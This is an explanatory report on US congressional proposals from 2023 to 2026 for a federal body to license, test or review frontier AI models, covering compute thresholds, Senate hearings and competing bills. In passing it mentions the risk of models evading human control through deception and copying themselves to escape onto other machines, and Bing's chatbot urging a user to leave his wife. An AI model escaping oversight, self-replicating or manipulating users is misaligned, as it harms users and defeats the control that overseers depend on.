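# Proposals in the US Congress for a federal body to oversee frontier AI, 2023 to 2026

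## What a federal AI overseer would do, and how a bill becomes law

Since 2023, members of the US Congress have proposed federal bodies to license, test or review the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, known as frontier models. Three of the Senate proposals had sponsors from both parties. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, released a licensing plan in 2023. Mitt Romney and four colleagues proposed an AI Safety Review Office in 2024. In 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed a bill to require testing at the Department of Energy. None of the three has become law, nor have any of the bills that followed in 2026.

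The proposals stem from worry about a few extreme harms. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), President Biden's main order on AI, lists three: a model could automate powerful cyberattacks, evade human control through deception, or make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model's developer, the company that trains it, normally learns of such a capability first and, without a law, decides alone whether to tell anyone.

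### The tools, from weakest to strongest

Under a registration rule, a developer must tell the government that it exists, or that it has a certain kind of model, but does not have to ask for permission. Officials can use the resulting list to see whom to call in an emergency and whom a stricter rule would cover, but they cannot tell from it whether a model is dangerous.

Under a reporting requirement, a developer tells the overseer at set times what models it is training, what its own tests found, and how it protects the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run). Officials can ask questions or alert the agencies that deal with weapons and hacking, but they still rely on the developer's account of itself.

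Incident reporting rules require a developer to tell the government about a failure, a security breach or a near miss within a fixed time. The European Union's AI Act already obliges developers of the largest models to report serious incidents, as Heim and Koessler note in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). Officials learn from these reports how models fail in actual use and can warn other developers with the same weakness, though often after the damage is done.

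An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. One common form is red-teaming, in which testers attack the model as an adversary would. When a developer runs the evaluation, it chooses the questions that officials see answered. Government testing lets officials choose the questions, but it requires access to the model and staff who can interpret the results. Even government tests can miss capabilities, some of which appear only after further training or cleverer prompting, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*.

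In an audit, an outside examiner checks the developer's records and conduct against a standard. For example, the examiner checks whether the company ran the tests it reported and whether it guards the model's weights as it claims. The government learns from the audit whether the developer's reports are accurate, and it can use the findings as evidence for a penalty where a statute provides for one.

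In a pre-deployment review, officials examine a model before the developer gives outsiders access to it, though the developer's own staff may already be using it. Officials can learn of a danger while there is still time to act, but the right to examine a model does not include the right to block its release. President Trump's order of June 2026 provides for limited government access to certain frontier models before release, for a shorter period than the 90 days in an earlier outline, but expressly rules out licensing or preclearance, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). An official who finds something alarming under that order can warn the company and try to persuade it to act.

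Under licensing, a developer may not build or release a model until a public body approves it. That body can require reports, tests and audits as a condition of approval, so how much it learns depends on what it thinks to ask for. However, a slow or mistaken licensing office also holds up harmless models.

An order to stop applies to a model already in training or in use. It is the most forceful tool, but officials can use it well only if they have learned where the danger lies through some other requirement. It also cannot recall copies of a model's weights once the developer has published them.

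### The compute threshold

All of these tools need a rule for deciding which models they cover. The usual rule is a compute threshold, based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. In the bills in Congress, the threshold is usually 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, turned the number into money in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024). He took Nvidia's H100, then the company's latest chip for AI work, which can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and assumed that a developer gets 40 percent of that in practice. That makes 8 × 10^14 operations a second, or 2.88 × 10^18 an hour. Then:

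10^26 ÷ (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 34.7 million chip-hours

At $2 per chip-hour, the computing would cost about $69 million. Clark raised this estimate by half, to $104 million, to allow for bugs and failed runs. The original $69 million would pay for 10,000 such chips to run for about 145 days. These are early 2024 prices for computing alone, and they fall as chips improve.

Heim and Koessler give several reasons to count the operations used in training, even though the worry is about what a model can do. Researchers have found that a model's prediction errors shrink fairly regularly as training compute grows, a pattern called scaling laws, and models that make fewer errors tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate the number of operations before training starts, because it has to budget for the chips, but it can test a model's abilities only once the model exists. The cloud company that rents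 out the chips can confirm the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. A high threshold also leaves universities and small firms alone.

Compute is still a crude measure of risk, as its defenders admit. It correlates with error, error with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker (2024) questions whether a model's risk changes at any particular amount of compute. The measure fits some models poorly on both sides of the threshold. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals. A small model trained mainly on biological data may be dangerous even if its training used far fewer than 10^26 operations.

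The level of capability that a compute threshold corresponds to also changes over time. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. Improvements made after the main training run can have the same effect as increasing training compute fivefold, and in some cases more than twentyfold. The number of models above the threshold is also growing. Grok-3, in February 2025, was the first model that the research group Epoch AI placed above 10^26 operations. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

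Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should use a compute threshold as a first filter to identify which models to examine, then choose safeguards based on closer tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. This seems right, and it matters more for licensing than for reporting. A harmless model that crosses the threshold would mean only some paperwork for its developer under a reporting rule, but a licensing rule could keep it off the market.

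### What the government had in 2023 and 2024

When the first Senate proposals appeared, federal oversight of frontier models was almost entirely voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, had published the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary method for finding and handling the risks of AI systems. In his order, Biden told NIST to add a companion guide for generative AI and to write guidelines for red-teaming.

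NIST also housed the US AI Safety Institute, which Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024) traces to the same order and dates to February 2024. That August, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research, Testing and Evaluation*, the agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. A government body could now evaluate models before deployment, but only if the developer agreed. The agreements had no legal force, as Jackson points out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), and no other developer had to sign one.

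Executive Order 14110 contained one real obligation, a reporting requirement. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require ongoing reports from companies developing or intending to develop "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health. Until the Secretary defined these models more precisely, the requirement covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A company had to describe its training plans, say who held the model weights and how it protected them, and share its red-team test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. The threshold for a cluster was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in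 under twelve days at full speed.

Until NIST issued its guidance, a company had to share the results of any tests it had run for certain dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a model's ability to copy itself, but section 4.2 of Biden's executive order did not require it to run those tests. The section also did not let Commerce delay or forbid a release. The order relied for its authority on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a critic of the order, describes as a Cold War–era law giving the president powers to ensure the nation's defense. In September 2024 Commerce proposed a regulation to carry out the reporting duty, but had not finalized it when Biden left office.

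None of this had its own statute. A president may amend or revoke any predecessor's executive order, as the Congressional Research Service (CRS) explains in *Executive Orders*, and can do so at once. The Constitution does not let a president repeal a statute alone, according to a CRS passage quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *What Can President Trump "Undo"?, & More from CRS*. CRS notes that policy statements and guidance documents are nearly as easy to withdraw as orders, because agencies issue them without the formal procedure that gives a regulation the force of law. An institute that rests on an order and a department's own decisions can be undone about as easily. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and his administration later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

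A statute would have outlasted the change of president, although a hostile administration can still leave a statutory office short of staff. A federal statute can also declare that its rules on a subject replace those of the states, which prevents states from enforcing their own. This is called preemption. California's legislature passed a frontier-model bill in 2024, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but the governor vetoed it. Many developers would prefer one set of federal rules to fifty sets of state rules. Opponents of preemption fear that Congress will override the state rules and put little in their place.

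### From framework to law

Senators sometimes announce a framework, which is a statement of principles, rather than a bill. A framework may call for an oversight body without settling which models the body would cover, whom it would employ or what fines it could impose. Congress cannot enact a framework because, unlike a bill, it contains no legal text. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley announced their 2023 plan as a framework and proposed their 2025 testing program in a bill.

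The Senate normally sends a new bill to the committee responsible for its main subject. Every committee receives far more bills than it can handle, and its chair decides which ones the members will consider. If the chair takes up a bill, the committee may hold a hearing before it holds a markup, a meeting at which members vote on amendments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025). At the end of the markup, a simple majority can vote to send the bill to the full Senate.

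The bill now joins a calendar of measures that the Senate may debate, many of which it never does. Floor time is scarce, and the majority leader largely decides how to use it. On most questions, a bare majority cannot end debate, so opponents can filibuster, delaying a final vote by prolonging debate or threatening to. To break a filibuster, 16 senators sign a motion for cloture, and the Senate votes on it two session days later. If three-fifths of the Senate (usually 60 senators) agree, the Senate can consider the bill for up to 30 more hours before the final vote. That vote needs only a majority, but a bill with 55 supporters may never reach it because cloture needs more. The leader may have to go through this process twice, once to take the bill up and once to end debate on it.

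The Senate can skip these steps by unanimous consent. A senator asks the chamber to take up or pass a bill, and the request succeeds unless someone objects. A senator can often block a request just by telling the leader beforehand that they object, which is called placing a hold. Sponsors can also try to attach their text to another bill that is already advancing, because the Senate mostly does not require amendments to be related to the bill.

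The House must then pass identical text. House leaders have more control over the agenda than Senate leaders do. They can use a fast procedure, which allows 40 minutes of debate and requires a two-thirds vote, or one tailored to the bill, which requires only a majority. If the House changes anything, the two chambers must agree on a single text before the bill can go to the president. The president then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of those voting in each chamber, and attempts rarely succeed, so sponsors usually have to accommodate the president's position long before Congress passes the bill.

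All of these steps must happen within one two-year Congress. The bills of 2023 and 2024 belonged to the 118th Congress, which ended on January 3, 2025, and those of 2025 and 2026 belong to the 119th, which ends on January 3, 2027. A bill that has not passed both chambers by the end of its Congress lapses. To revive it, its sponsors must reintroduce it under a new number and start again in committee.

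## The 2023 licensing framework of Senators Blumenthal and Hawley

Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 plan was a framework, so it never entered the legislative process. Blumenthal chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They held two hearings on AI, published the framework, and then held a third hearing to discuss it. Licensing comes first in the framework, but the idea came from a witness who ran an AI company, and neither senator mentioned it in his opening remarks at the first hearing.

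### The hearing of May 16, 2023

Blumenthal opened the hearing by playing a recording in which software trained on his floor speeches imitated his voice, reading words written by ChatGPT. He then said AI companies should test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access and answer in court for the harm they cause. The official transcript is the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

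Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested that the government consider licensing and testing requirements for models above a certain level of capability. When Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses for specific rules, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort above that level and could revoke the license. A model would have to pass set tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself and escape onto other machines. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

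Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked Altman where the law should draw the line. Altman answered that the easiest measure would be the amount of compute that goes into a model, though the figure would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a line based on what a model can do. Asked for examples, he named a model that can influence a person's beliefs or behavior and one that could help create new biological agents. Specialists can at least try to test for biological ability, but the persuasion test looks much less workable because any fluent chatbot sometimes changes someone's mind.

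Altman told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licensing not for what models could do in 2023 but for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do. The senators left this limit out of their framework four months later and named GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time of the hearing, as their example of what to license.

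Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, wanted more government oversight than Altman did. He thought the country probably needed a cabinet-level organization for AI, because the risks were numerous and the field moved too fast for agencies with other duties. Under his proposal, a company would have to make a safety case, an argument that the benefits outweigh the harms, before releasing a product to 100 million people. Qualified outside scientists would review that argument, much as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a drug. The agency would monitor the product after release and could recall it.

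Marcus proposed reviewing systems based on how many people they reach, while Altman proposed licensing models based on how powerful they are. A very capable model that a developer uses only internally would therefore not need Marcus's review, and a weak but popular chatbot would not need Altman's license. Marcus did not object to research, or to releases to a million or even ten million users, where a company might find the faults before most people encountered them.

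Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed with both men. She asked Congress to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself, with the strictest rules for the riskiest uses. Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, compared AI to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a license, and asked her whether AI needed an agency too. She did not think so, though she conceded that some tools might need a license. She worried that Congress would spend its time on a new agency when existing regulators could already be dealing with present harms. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. When Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, later asked whether she could imagine a need for a specialized agency, she said, "Oh, absolutely."

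Hawley distrusted the idea of an agency and instead proposed a federal right for anyone harmed by AI to sue the company. Marcus did not want to rule out lawsuits but doubted that they would be enough on their own. He said that cases can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for example on misinformation produced in bulk. When Hawley asked whether he really thought the courts were slower than Congress, Marcus replied that in some ways they were.

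Hawley also raised an open letter that called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Marcus had signed it, but he mainly wanted to halt mass releases until companies had good safety cases. Altman preferred requiring models to meet standards over pausing for a fixed period. Blumenthal warned that foreign rivals would not stop. Licensing appealed to people who wanted neither a pause nor business as usual, because work could continue while officials kept the power to hold back a particular model.

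### What the framework contained

The senators announced the framework on September 8, 2023, according to Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog. The one-page text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal has five parts, the first of which is the licensing regime.

The part on legal accountability would let both the oversight body and private citizens act against AI companies for harms such as breaches of privacy or civil rights. It would also make clear that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI. The framework thus included both the lawsuits Hawley wanted and the agency he distrusted. The part on national security called for export controls and sanctions to keep advanced models and chips from China, Russia and other adversaries. The part on transparency would have developers disclose essential facts about a model's training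 data, limitations, accuracy and safety, and the oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents. The part on consumers and children would give people notice when AI makes a decision about them and a right to have a human review it.

The licensing part would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. Facial recognition has little to do with frontier AI, and a small company can build such a system with a tiny fraction of the computing power behind GPT-4, so the framework reached much further than anything Altman had proposed.

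To get a license, a developer would have to give the body information about its models and maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, adverse incident reporting, and data governance (rules for how the developer collects, checks and uses data).

The developer runs all four programs, and the framework does not provide for the oversight body to run its own tests. Altman had told the subcommittee in May that OpenAI spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. The testing condition would have required a company like OpenAI to do something it already did.

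The oversight body could audit companies seeking licenses, which is its main check on what developers report about themselves. The framework does not mention audits of companies that already hold a license, perhaps because the drafters assumed such audits were implied.

The body would cooperate with other enforcers, and the senators suggested letting state attorneys general enforce the same rules. Both men had held that office. A state attorney general can bring a case when the federal body lacks the staff or the will to do so. The body's staff would be subject to strong conflict-of-interest rules. The senators wanted these to prevent capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and to limit the revolving door between the agency and the companies.

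The body would also monitor and report on technical developments and AI's economic effects, including effects on employment. In May, Blumenthal had called mass job losses his biggest nightmare, but the framework does not address them beyond this reporting duty.

The heading uses the words "licensing regime," but no sentence in the text forbids an unlicensed developer from training or releasing a model. The text also doesn't make clear whether the license would apply to a company or to a model. The phrase "companies seeking licenses" suggests a company license, similar to a bank's charter. Licensing each model would be more like drug approval, with a new decision before every release. Under a company license, officials would have much less say over any particular model, including a dangerous one from a developer with a good record.

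The framework also has no threshold, of compute or anything else, to separate a sophisticated model from an ordinary one. The senators did not name an agency or say where in the government the new body would sit. They gave it no budget, set no deadline for deciding on applications, and provided no appeal for companies it turned down. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that studies security and new technology, noted that the framework also lacks definitions of safety, responsibility and harm, which the government needs before it can license AI companies properly.

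The one-page framework sets no deadline for deciding applications and provides no appeal. A document that short can't cover everything, but these omissions are especially serious in a licensing plan because the licensing body could in effect refuse an application by leaving it unanswered, without giving a reason.

### The hearing of September 12, 2023

Four days after the announcement, Blumenthal and Hawley presented the framework to three witnesses. Blumenthal said he had no pride of authorship and invited criticism, according to the official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2025).

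Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, gave the plan its warmest support. His written testimony, excerpted in Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* (2023), describes the framework as "a strong and positive step". He told the subcommittee that a license was indispensable for frontier models and the riskiest applications, and compared it to a driver's license. As he described it, a company could not make a model available until it had a license, which is a stronger rule than the framework's wording supports.

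Smith did not want a single agency to handle everything. He said the FDA should keep approving drugs and would need to develop its own ability to assess AI. He also wanted "safety brakes", meaning emergency stops for AI that controls things like the electrical grid. The framework uses the same phrase, but its examples are notice to the public and human review. Crowell's *Oversight of AI* (2023), a law firm's account of the hearing, lists Smith's proposal for duties along the AI supply chain to know the customer, the cloud and the content.

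Hawley tested how far Microsoft would go without a law. He asked Smith to raise the minimum age for the company's Bing chatbot from 13, and cited a *New York Times* writer whom the chatbot had urged to leave his wife. Smith would not commit to this. He replied that only 20,000 people had access at the time, that the writer had spent two hours trying to break the system, and that Microsoft had fixed the fault by the next day. Hawley said he did not want the company to learn from children's failures. Smith said that he was not asking for trust and that this was the reason for a licensing obligation. Hawley pointed out that no such obligation existed. The exchange is a good argument for review before release, because Microsoft fixed the fault quickly but only after the chatbot had urged the writer to leave his wife.

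William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, was less enthusiastic. He said existing laws already governed many uses of AI, and high-risk sectors could have extra licensing where necessary. This was close to Montgomery's position in May. Dally dismissed uncontrollable AGI as science fiction, arguing that a program can do no harm unless somebody connects its output to something harmful. He therefore recommended keeping a human between a model and any seriously harmful result.

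But this safeguard works only if every user adopts it. Marcus had already described Auto-GPT, open-source software that gave a model access to the internet and to source code. Its makers had not needed anyone's permission. Dally was more cautious in his written testimony where, according to Crowell, he accepted that frontier models might have unexpected capabilities that are hard to detect, and argued against releasing them before they are safe.

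Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, thought Congress risked doing too little. He said that audits, assessments and certifications are necessary, but that companies turn them into box-checking and keep the business model that caused the problem. He wanted legal duties of loyalty and care, liability for harmful design, and bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing.

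Hartzog praised the framework for using many different tools, but his criticism still applies to its licensing part. Every licensing condition is a program that the company itself maintains, so a developer could keep perfect records on a system that it should not have built.

### The case against licensing

Most of the main objections came up at the two hearings, sometimes from people who favored licensing. One was that licensing protects companies that are already large. Marcus warned in May that heavy burdens could keep out small companies, and Altman conceded that OpenAI could handle regulatory demands that a smaller company could not. The objection was strengthened by the fact that OpenAI and Microsoft, two of the leading companies, were asking for licensing. Dick Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the full committee, could not recall large corporations ever pleading for regulation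 before.

Altman answered this objection by proposing a threshold, so that only the most capable systems would need a license and startups, researchers and open-source projects would work under lighter rules. He said few companies could afford to train frontier models anyway, which left officials with fewer to watch. This is persuasive for a threshold of 10^26 operations, since a company that can pay for that much computing can also pay for compliance staff. But the framework contains no threshold, so as written it would also have covered a ten-person startup working on facial recognition, where the objection applies in full.

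Open-weight models, whose weights the developer publishes for anyone to copy, fit badly with any license. The developer cannot see what other people do with the copies, so it will miss many of the incidents it is supposed to report. Dally argued more broadly in September that AI algorithms are public, software crosses borders easily, and no country controls a chokepoint in AI development. If he was right, a US license would burden American developers while foreign ones published similar models without one.

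The best reply is that officials who want to prevent harm have to examine a model before its weights are published, because nobody can recall them afterward. Marcus made a similar argument for acting before mass releases in general. Altman had taken the opposite view on the chokepoint in May. He said that frontier models depend on a narrow supply of advanced chips, and that the power of the United States over the companies involved could let it set standards that other countries would have to work with. Dally's employer sells those chips abroad, which is a reason to discount his view somewhat. However, control over chips would do nothing about weights that are already public, and the framework does not mention open-weight models.

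Hawley warned of capture, saying that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they are supposed to regulate. An exchange in the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript of the May hearing unintentionally illustrates this concern. After Altman described the agency he had in mind, Kennedy asked whether he would be qualified to administer its rules. Altman, the head of a leading AI company that the agency would regulate, said that he loved his current job and offered to recommend people who were qualified.

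Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, had similar doubts. He said that one could think of five failures for every success in government regulation, and that companies would easily outmaneuver an agency without scientific expertise. The framework guards against weak enforcement by the agency by letting private citizens sue and possibly giving state attorneys general powers of their own. That is sensible, but it doesn't give the agency expertise. Strict conflict-of-interest rules may even make hiring harder, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them. The senators also proposed no budget for competing with those companies' salaries.

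Montgomery's more basic objection was that the law should regulate the uses of AI, because harm comes from what people do with it. She argued that a bank that relies on an AI tool and discriminates in granting credit is already responsible, whether a person or the tool made the decision. Hirono replied that the same tool can write a funny joke or help with election fraud, and she did not see how a rule based on uses could distinguish between them. Booker added that nobody yet knows all the high-risk uses. In September, Blumenthal answered those who thought existing law was enough. He said the country has general laws against unfair and deceptive competition, but people still accept that medical devices and cars need their own safety rules.

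Montgomery's approach suits lending and hiring, where a regulator can identify the company using a model and what it uses the model for. It does not suit the threat of biological weapons, because someone who wants a model's help with one will not file an impact assessment, and the developer may be the only party that officials can reach in advance. This is a good reason to examine the most capable models before release, but a weaker reason for licensing, because required tests and reports could reveal the same danger.

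Graham's reason for going further was that a company that can lose its license, and with it its business, has a strong incentive to behave. That incentive depends on companies believing the threat, and an agency might well hesitate to shut down a developer whose models millions of people and thousands of firms use every day.

Altman himself also mentioned the danger that an agency might slow American companies enough for China to move ahead. That danger depends mostly on how long it takes to get a license. The framework sets no deadline for deciding on applications, so its supporters can say little in reply.

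### What became of the framework

Blumenthal told the September hearing that he hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Inside Privacy reported that he had told a Connecticut news outlet he hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by then. CSET noted news reports that the framework would form the basis of a bill.

Kennedy said at the hearing that senators were not nearly ready to write a well-designed bill. Most of them, he said, had only a general impression that AI could make life better if it did not make it worse first. He expected small steps, such as the bill he was offering with Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, to tell consumers when AI has generated what they see and who owns the system.

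Kennedy's forecast proved more accurate, as the year ended without the detailed text and no bill to create the licensing regime appears to have followed. AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and proposals, lists the framework as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from September 2024. The subcommittee was still gathering testimony that month, and Hendrix's *Transcript* (2024) lists former employees of OpenAI and Google among the witnesses.

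Narrower ideas did become bills. On the day of the September 2023 hearing, Hawley joined Amy Klobuchar, Coons and Susan Collins in introducing a bill to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections, a harm the framework had singled out. In July 2025, he and Blumenthal introduced a bill on consumers' data rights and the use of copyrighted works to train AI, according to PYMNTS. Later that year, the pair returned to frontier models and proposed mandatory testing at the Department of Energy.

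## Other federal designs and the Senate leaders' roadmap, 2023 to 2024

While Blumenthal and Hawley promoted their licensing framework, other senators introduced bills with different designs. Two pairs of senators wanted a new commission for digital platforms that would also deal with AI. John Thune, a South Dakota Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, wanted companies to certify their own riskiest systems. Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, wanted to write the voluntary US AI Safety Institute into law.

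### Commissions for digital platforms

Michael Bennet, a Colorado Democrat, first proposed a Federal Digital Platform Commission in 2022, months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. He and Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, introduced a new version on May 18, 2023, two days after Altman asked senators for a licensing agency. Under their Digital Platform Commission Act, five commissioners would write rules for online platforms, investigate them and fine violators. The new version widened the definition of a platform to include services whose content is generated mainly by algorithms, which would cover chatbots. The commission could also impose heavier duties, such as algorithm audits, on platforms it judged systemically important.

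Bennet argued for a commission because Congress has neither the expertise nor the speed to regulate each new technology by statute. That is a fair point about AI, where a threshold can go out of date within a couple of years. But the commission would oversee platforms, which have users, so like the review Marcus proposed, it would probably miss a model that only the developer's staff can use. It might learn that a popular chatbot gives children dangerous advice, but it would be much less likely to learn, before release, that a new model could help someone make a weapon.

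Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act in July 2023. The bill would create a commission to handle competition, privacy and harm to users. The largest platforms would need a license from the commission's Office of Licensing, and the commission could revoke a license for repeated, egregious and illegal misconduct.

The license has a different purpose from the one in the similar Blumenthal-Hawley plan. Graham and Warren defined a dominant platform by the number of its users and the size of its owner, regardless of what its AI models can do. Google would have needed a license because of its existing platforms, even if its AI were weak, while a small laboratory with the most dangerous model in the country might not have needed one.

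Neither bill received a committee vote. Both combined AI with the older issues of competition, privacy and online speech, and regulating each of those had its own opponents. A senator who backed either bill to get tests for frontier models would also have had to accept a new regulator for much of the internet.

### Companies that certify themselves

Thune and Klobuchar introduced their bill on November 15, 2023, and the Commerce Committee later rewrote it. Both versions appear in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023). The bill sorts AI systems by use, as IBM's Montgomery had recommended to Blumenthal's subcommittee, and contains no compute threshold.

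The lightest duty would require online platforms to tell users when they show them AI-generated content. In the committee's version, a high-impact system makes or largely takes over decisions about a person's access to housing, employment, credit, education, health care, government services or insurance. A critical-impact system collects or analyzes people's biometric data without their consent, helps run critical infrastructure such as the electrical grid, or guides decisions in criminal justice. A system qualifies as high-impact or critical-impact only if its use also poses a significant risk to safety or violates legal rights.

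Most of the duties fall on the deployer, the organization that puts a system to use, rather than on the developer. The deployer of a high-impact system would send the Secretary of Commerce a report before deployment and every year afterward. The deployer of a critical-impact system would have to assess its risks at least 30 days before release, but would then have 90 days to report on the assessment. A deployer that finished the assessment on the last permitted day could therefore report 60 days after release. The Secretary could ask for more information, but could not prohibit a release based on the report.

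Certification applies only to critical-impact systems, and it would have taken some time to begin:

1. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary sets up an advisory committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities and nonprofit groups.
2. Within a year, the Secretary writes a three-year plan for certification.
3. The Secretary then issues standards for testing and evaluating these systems, after consulting the committee and the public. A standard normally takes effect between 180 days and one year after the Secretary issues it.
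4. Each deployer certifies to the Secretary that its system meets the standards that apply.

If the plan took its full year, the first standard would normally take effect at least 18 months after enactment. Until then, the Secretary could not enforce the requirements that the standard covered.

The company checks its own system. The committee dropped "Self" from this step's original heading, "Self-Certification of Compliance", but the company still does the certifying. A deployer may not issue a certificate if, using reasonable care, it would have known that the certificate was false or misleading in an important respect, so it cannot escape blame by choosing not to check.

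After learning that a certified system did not meet the standard, the Secretary would notify the deployer and order it to fix the problem. The deployer would have ten days to report what had gone wrong and how it had responded. If the remedy was inadequate, the Secretary could impose a fine of up to $300,000 or twice the value of the product, whichever was greater. For an intentional violation, the Secretary could bar the company from deploying such systems, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop the violation.

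The bill contains a power to take systems off the market, but only as a punishment for breaking the rules. A company that followed every rule and reported an alarming danger could still release its system. The committee also added a power to investigate, which is important because companies certify their own compliance. The original text left it unclear how the Secretary would discover a false certificate.

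The Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, praised the bill as narrowly targeted and said it avoided overregulation. The Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the pause letter Marcus had signed, objected that the bill was too narrow and wanted the most advanced general-purpose systems to count as critical-impact regardless of their use. It also asked Congress to let the Secretary block systems that posed an unacceptable risk, to remove the chance to fix a violation before any penalty, and to scale fines to a company's revenue.

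The institute was right about frontier models. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon would not be a critical-impact system unless someone also used it to run a power plant or for another listed purpose. The developer's main duty was to tell its customers about the training data and the model's known risks, so the government would have heard about a model secondhand, if at all. The original definition of significant risk made this worse by requiring a risk to be severe, intense, highly probable and long-lasting in combination. Read literally, that excludes an unlikely catastrophe. The committee's version treats severe harm as enough.

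### A statute for the voluntary institute

Cantwell and Young introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act in April 2024, with John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. It would have written the AI Safety Institute at NIST into law. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Bipartisan Bill to Ensure U.S. Leads Global AI Innovation*, the institute would develop measurement methods, voluntary guidelines and tests for advanced models. The bill would also have set up testbeds, shared facilities where NIST, the Energy Department's national laboratories and private companies could evaluate the most complex models. It also proposed research prizes and public access to federal datasets.

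No developer would have had to submit a model, follow a guideline or report a result. The institute's position would have been much the same as under its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

The bill offered the institute permanence. Trump's campaign platform included a promise to repeal Biden's order, which put the institute's future in doubt, according to NOTUS's *Republicans and Democrats Hope for a Crumb of AI Legislation*. The bill would also have let the institute build up the staff and methods that any mandatory program would need later. This benefit is modest but real, because officials who have never tested a frontier model would struggle to run a licensing office.

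OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft endorsed the bill, Transformer reported. The committee counted more than 45 companies and other organizations, including some safety advocates, that urged the Senate to pass it. Many of these companies would have fought a licensing requirement, so their support is weak evidence that the bill would have reduced any risk, although the safety groups also wanted the institute to survive.

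Two smaller bills had similar aims. The TEST AI Act would have expanded federal testbeds for trustworthy AI systems. The VET AI Act would have required NIST to write voluntary guidelines for companies to check their own AI systems and for outsiders to check them, according to CongressDocket's *Validation and Evaluation for Trustworthy (VET) Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024).

### The Insight Forums and the roadmap

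Chuck Schumer, the New York Democrat who was then Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were too slow for AI. He and Senators Young, Mike Rounds (a South Dakota Republican) and Martin Heinrich (a New Mexico Democrat) held nine closed meetings called AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023. The first took place the day after Smith and Dally testified on the licensing framework. Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg attended it, along with labor and civil rights leaders.

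Schumer asked the guests at that forum whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and said afterward that everyone had raised a hand. This response reveals very little, because Dally's employer, which opposed broad licensing, could agree as easily as Altman, who had asked for it. Hawley refused to attend and objected to inviting the largest technology companies to advise Congress in private. Warren complained that senators could not question the executives aloud.

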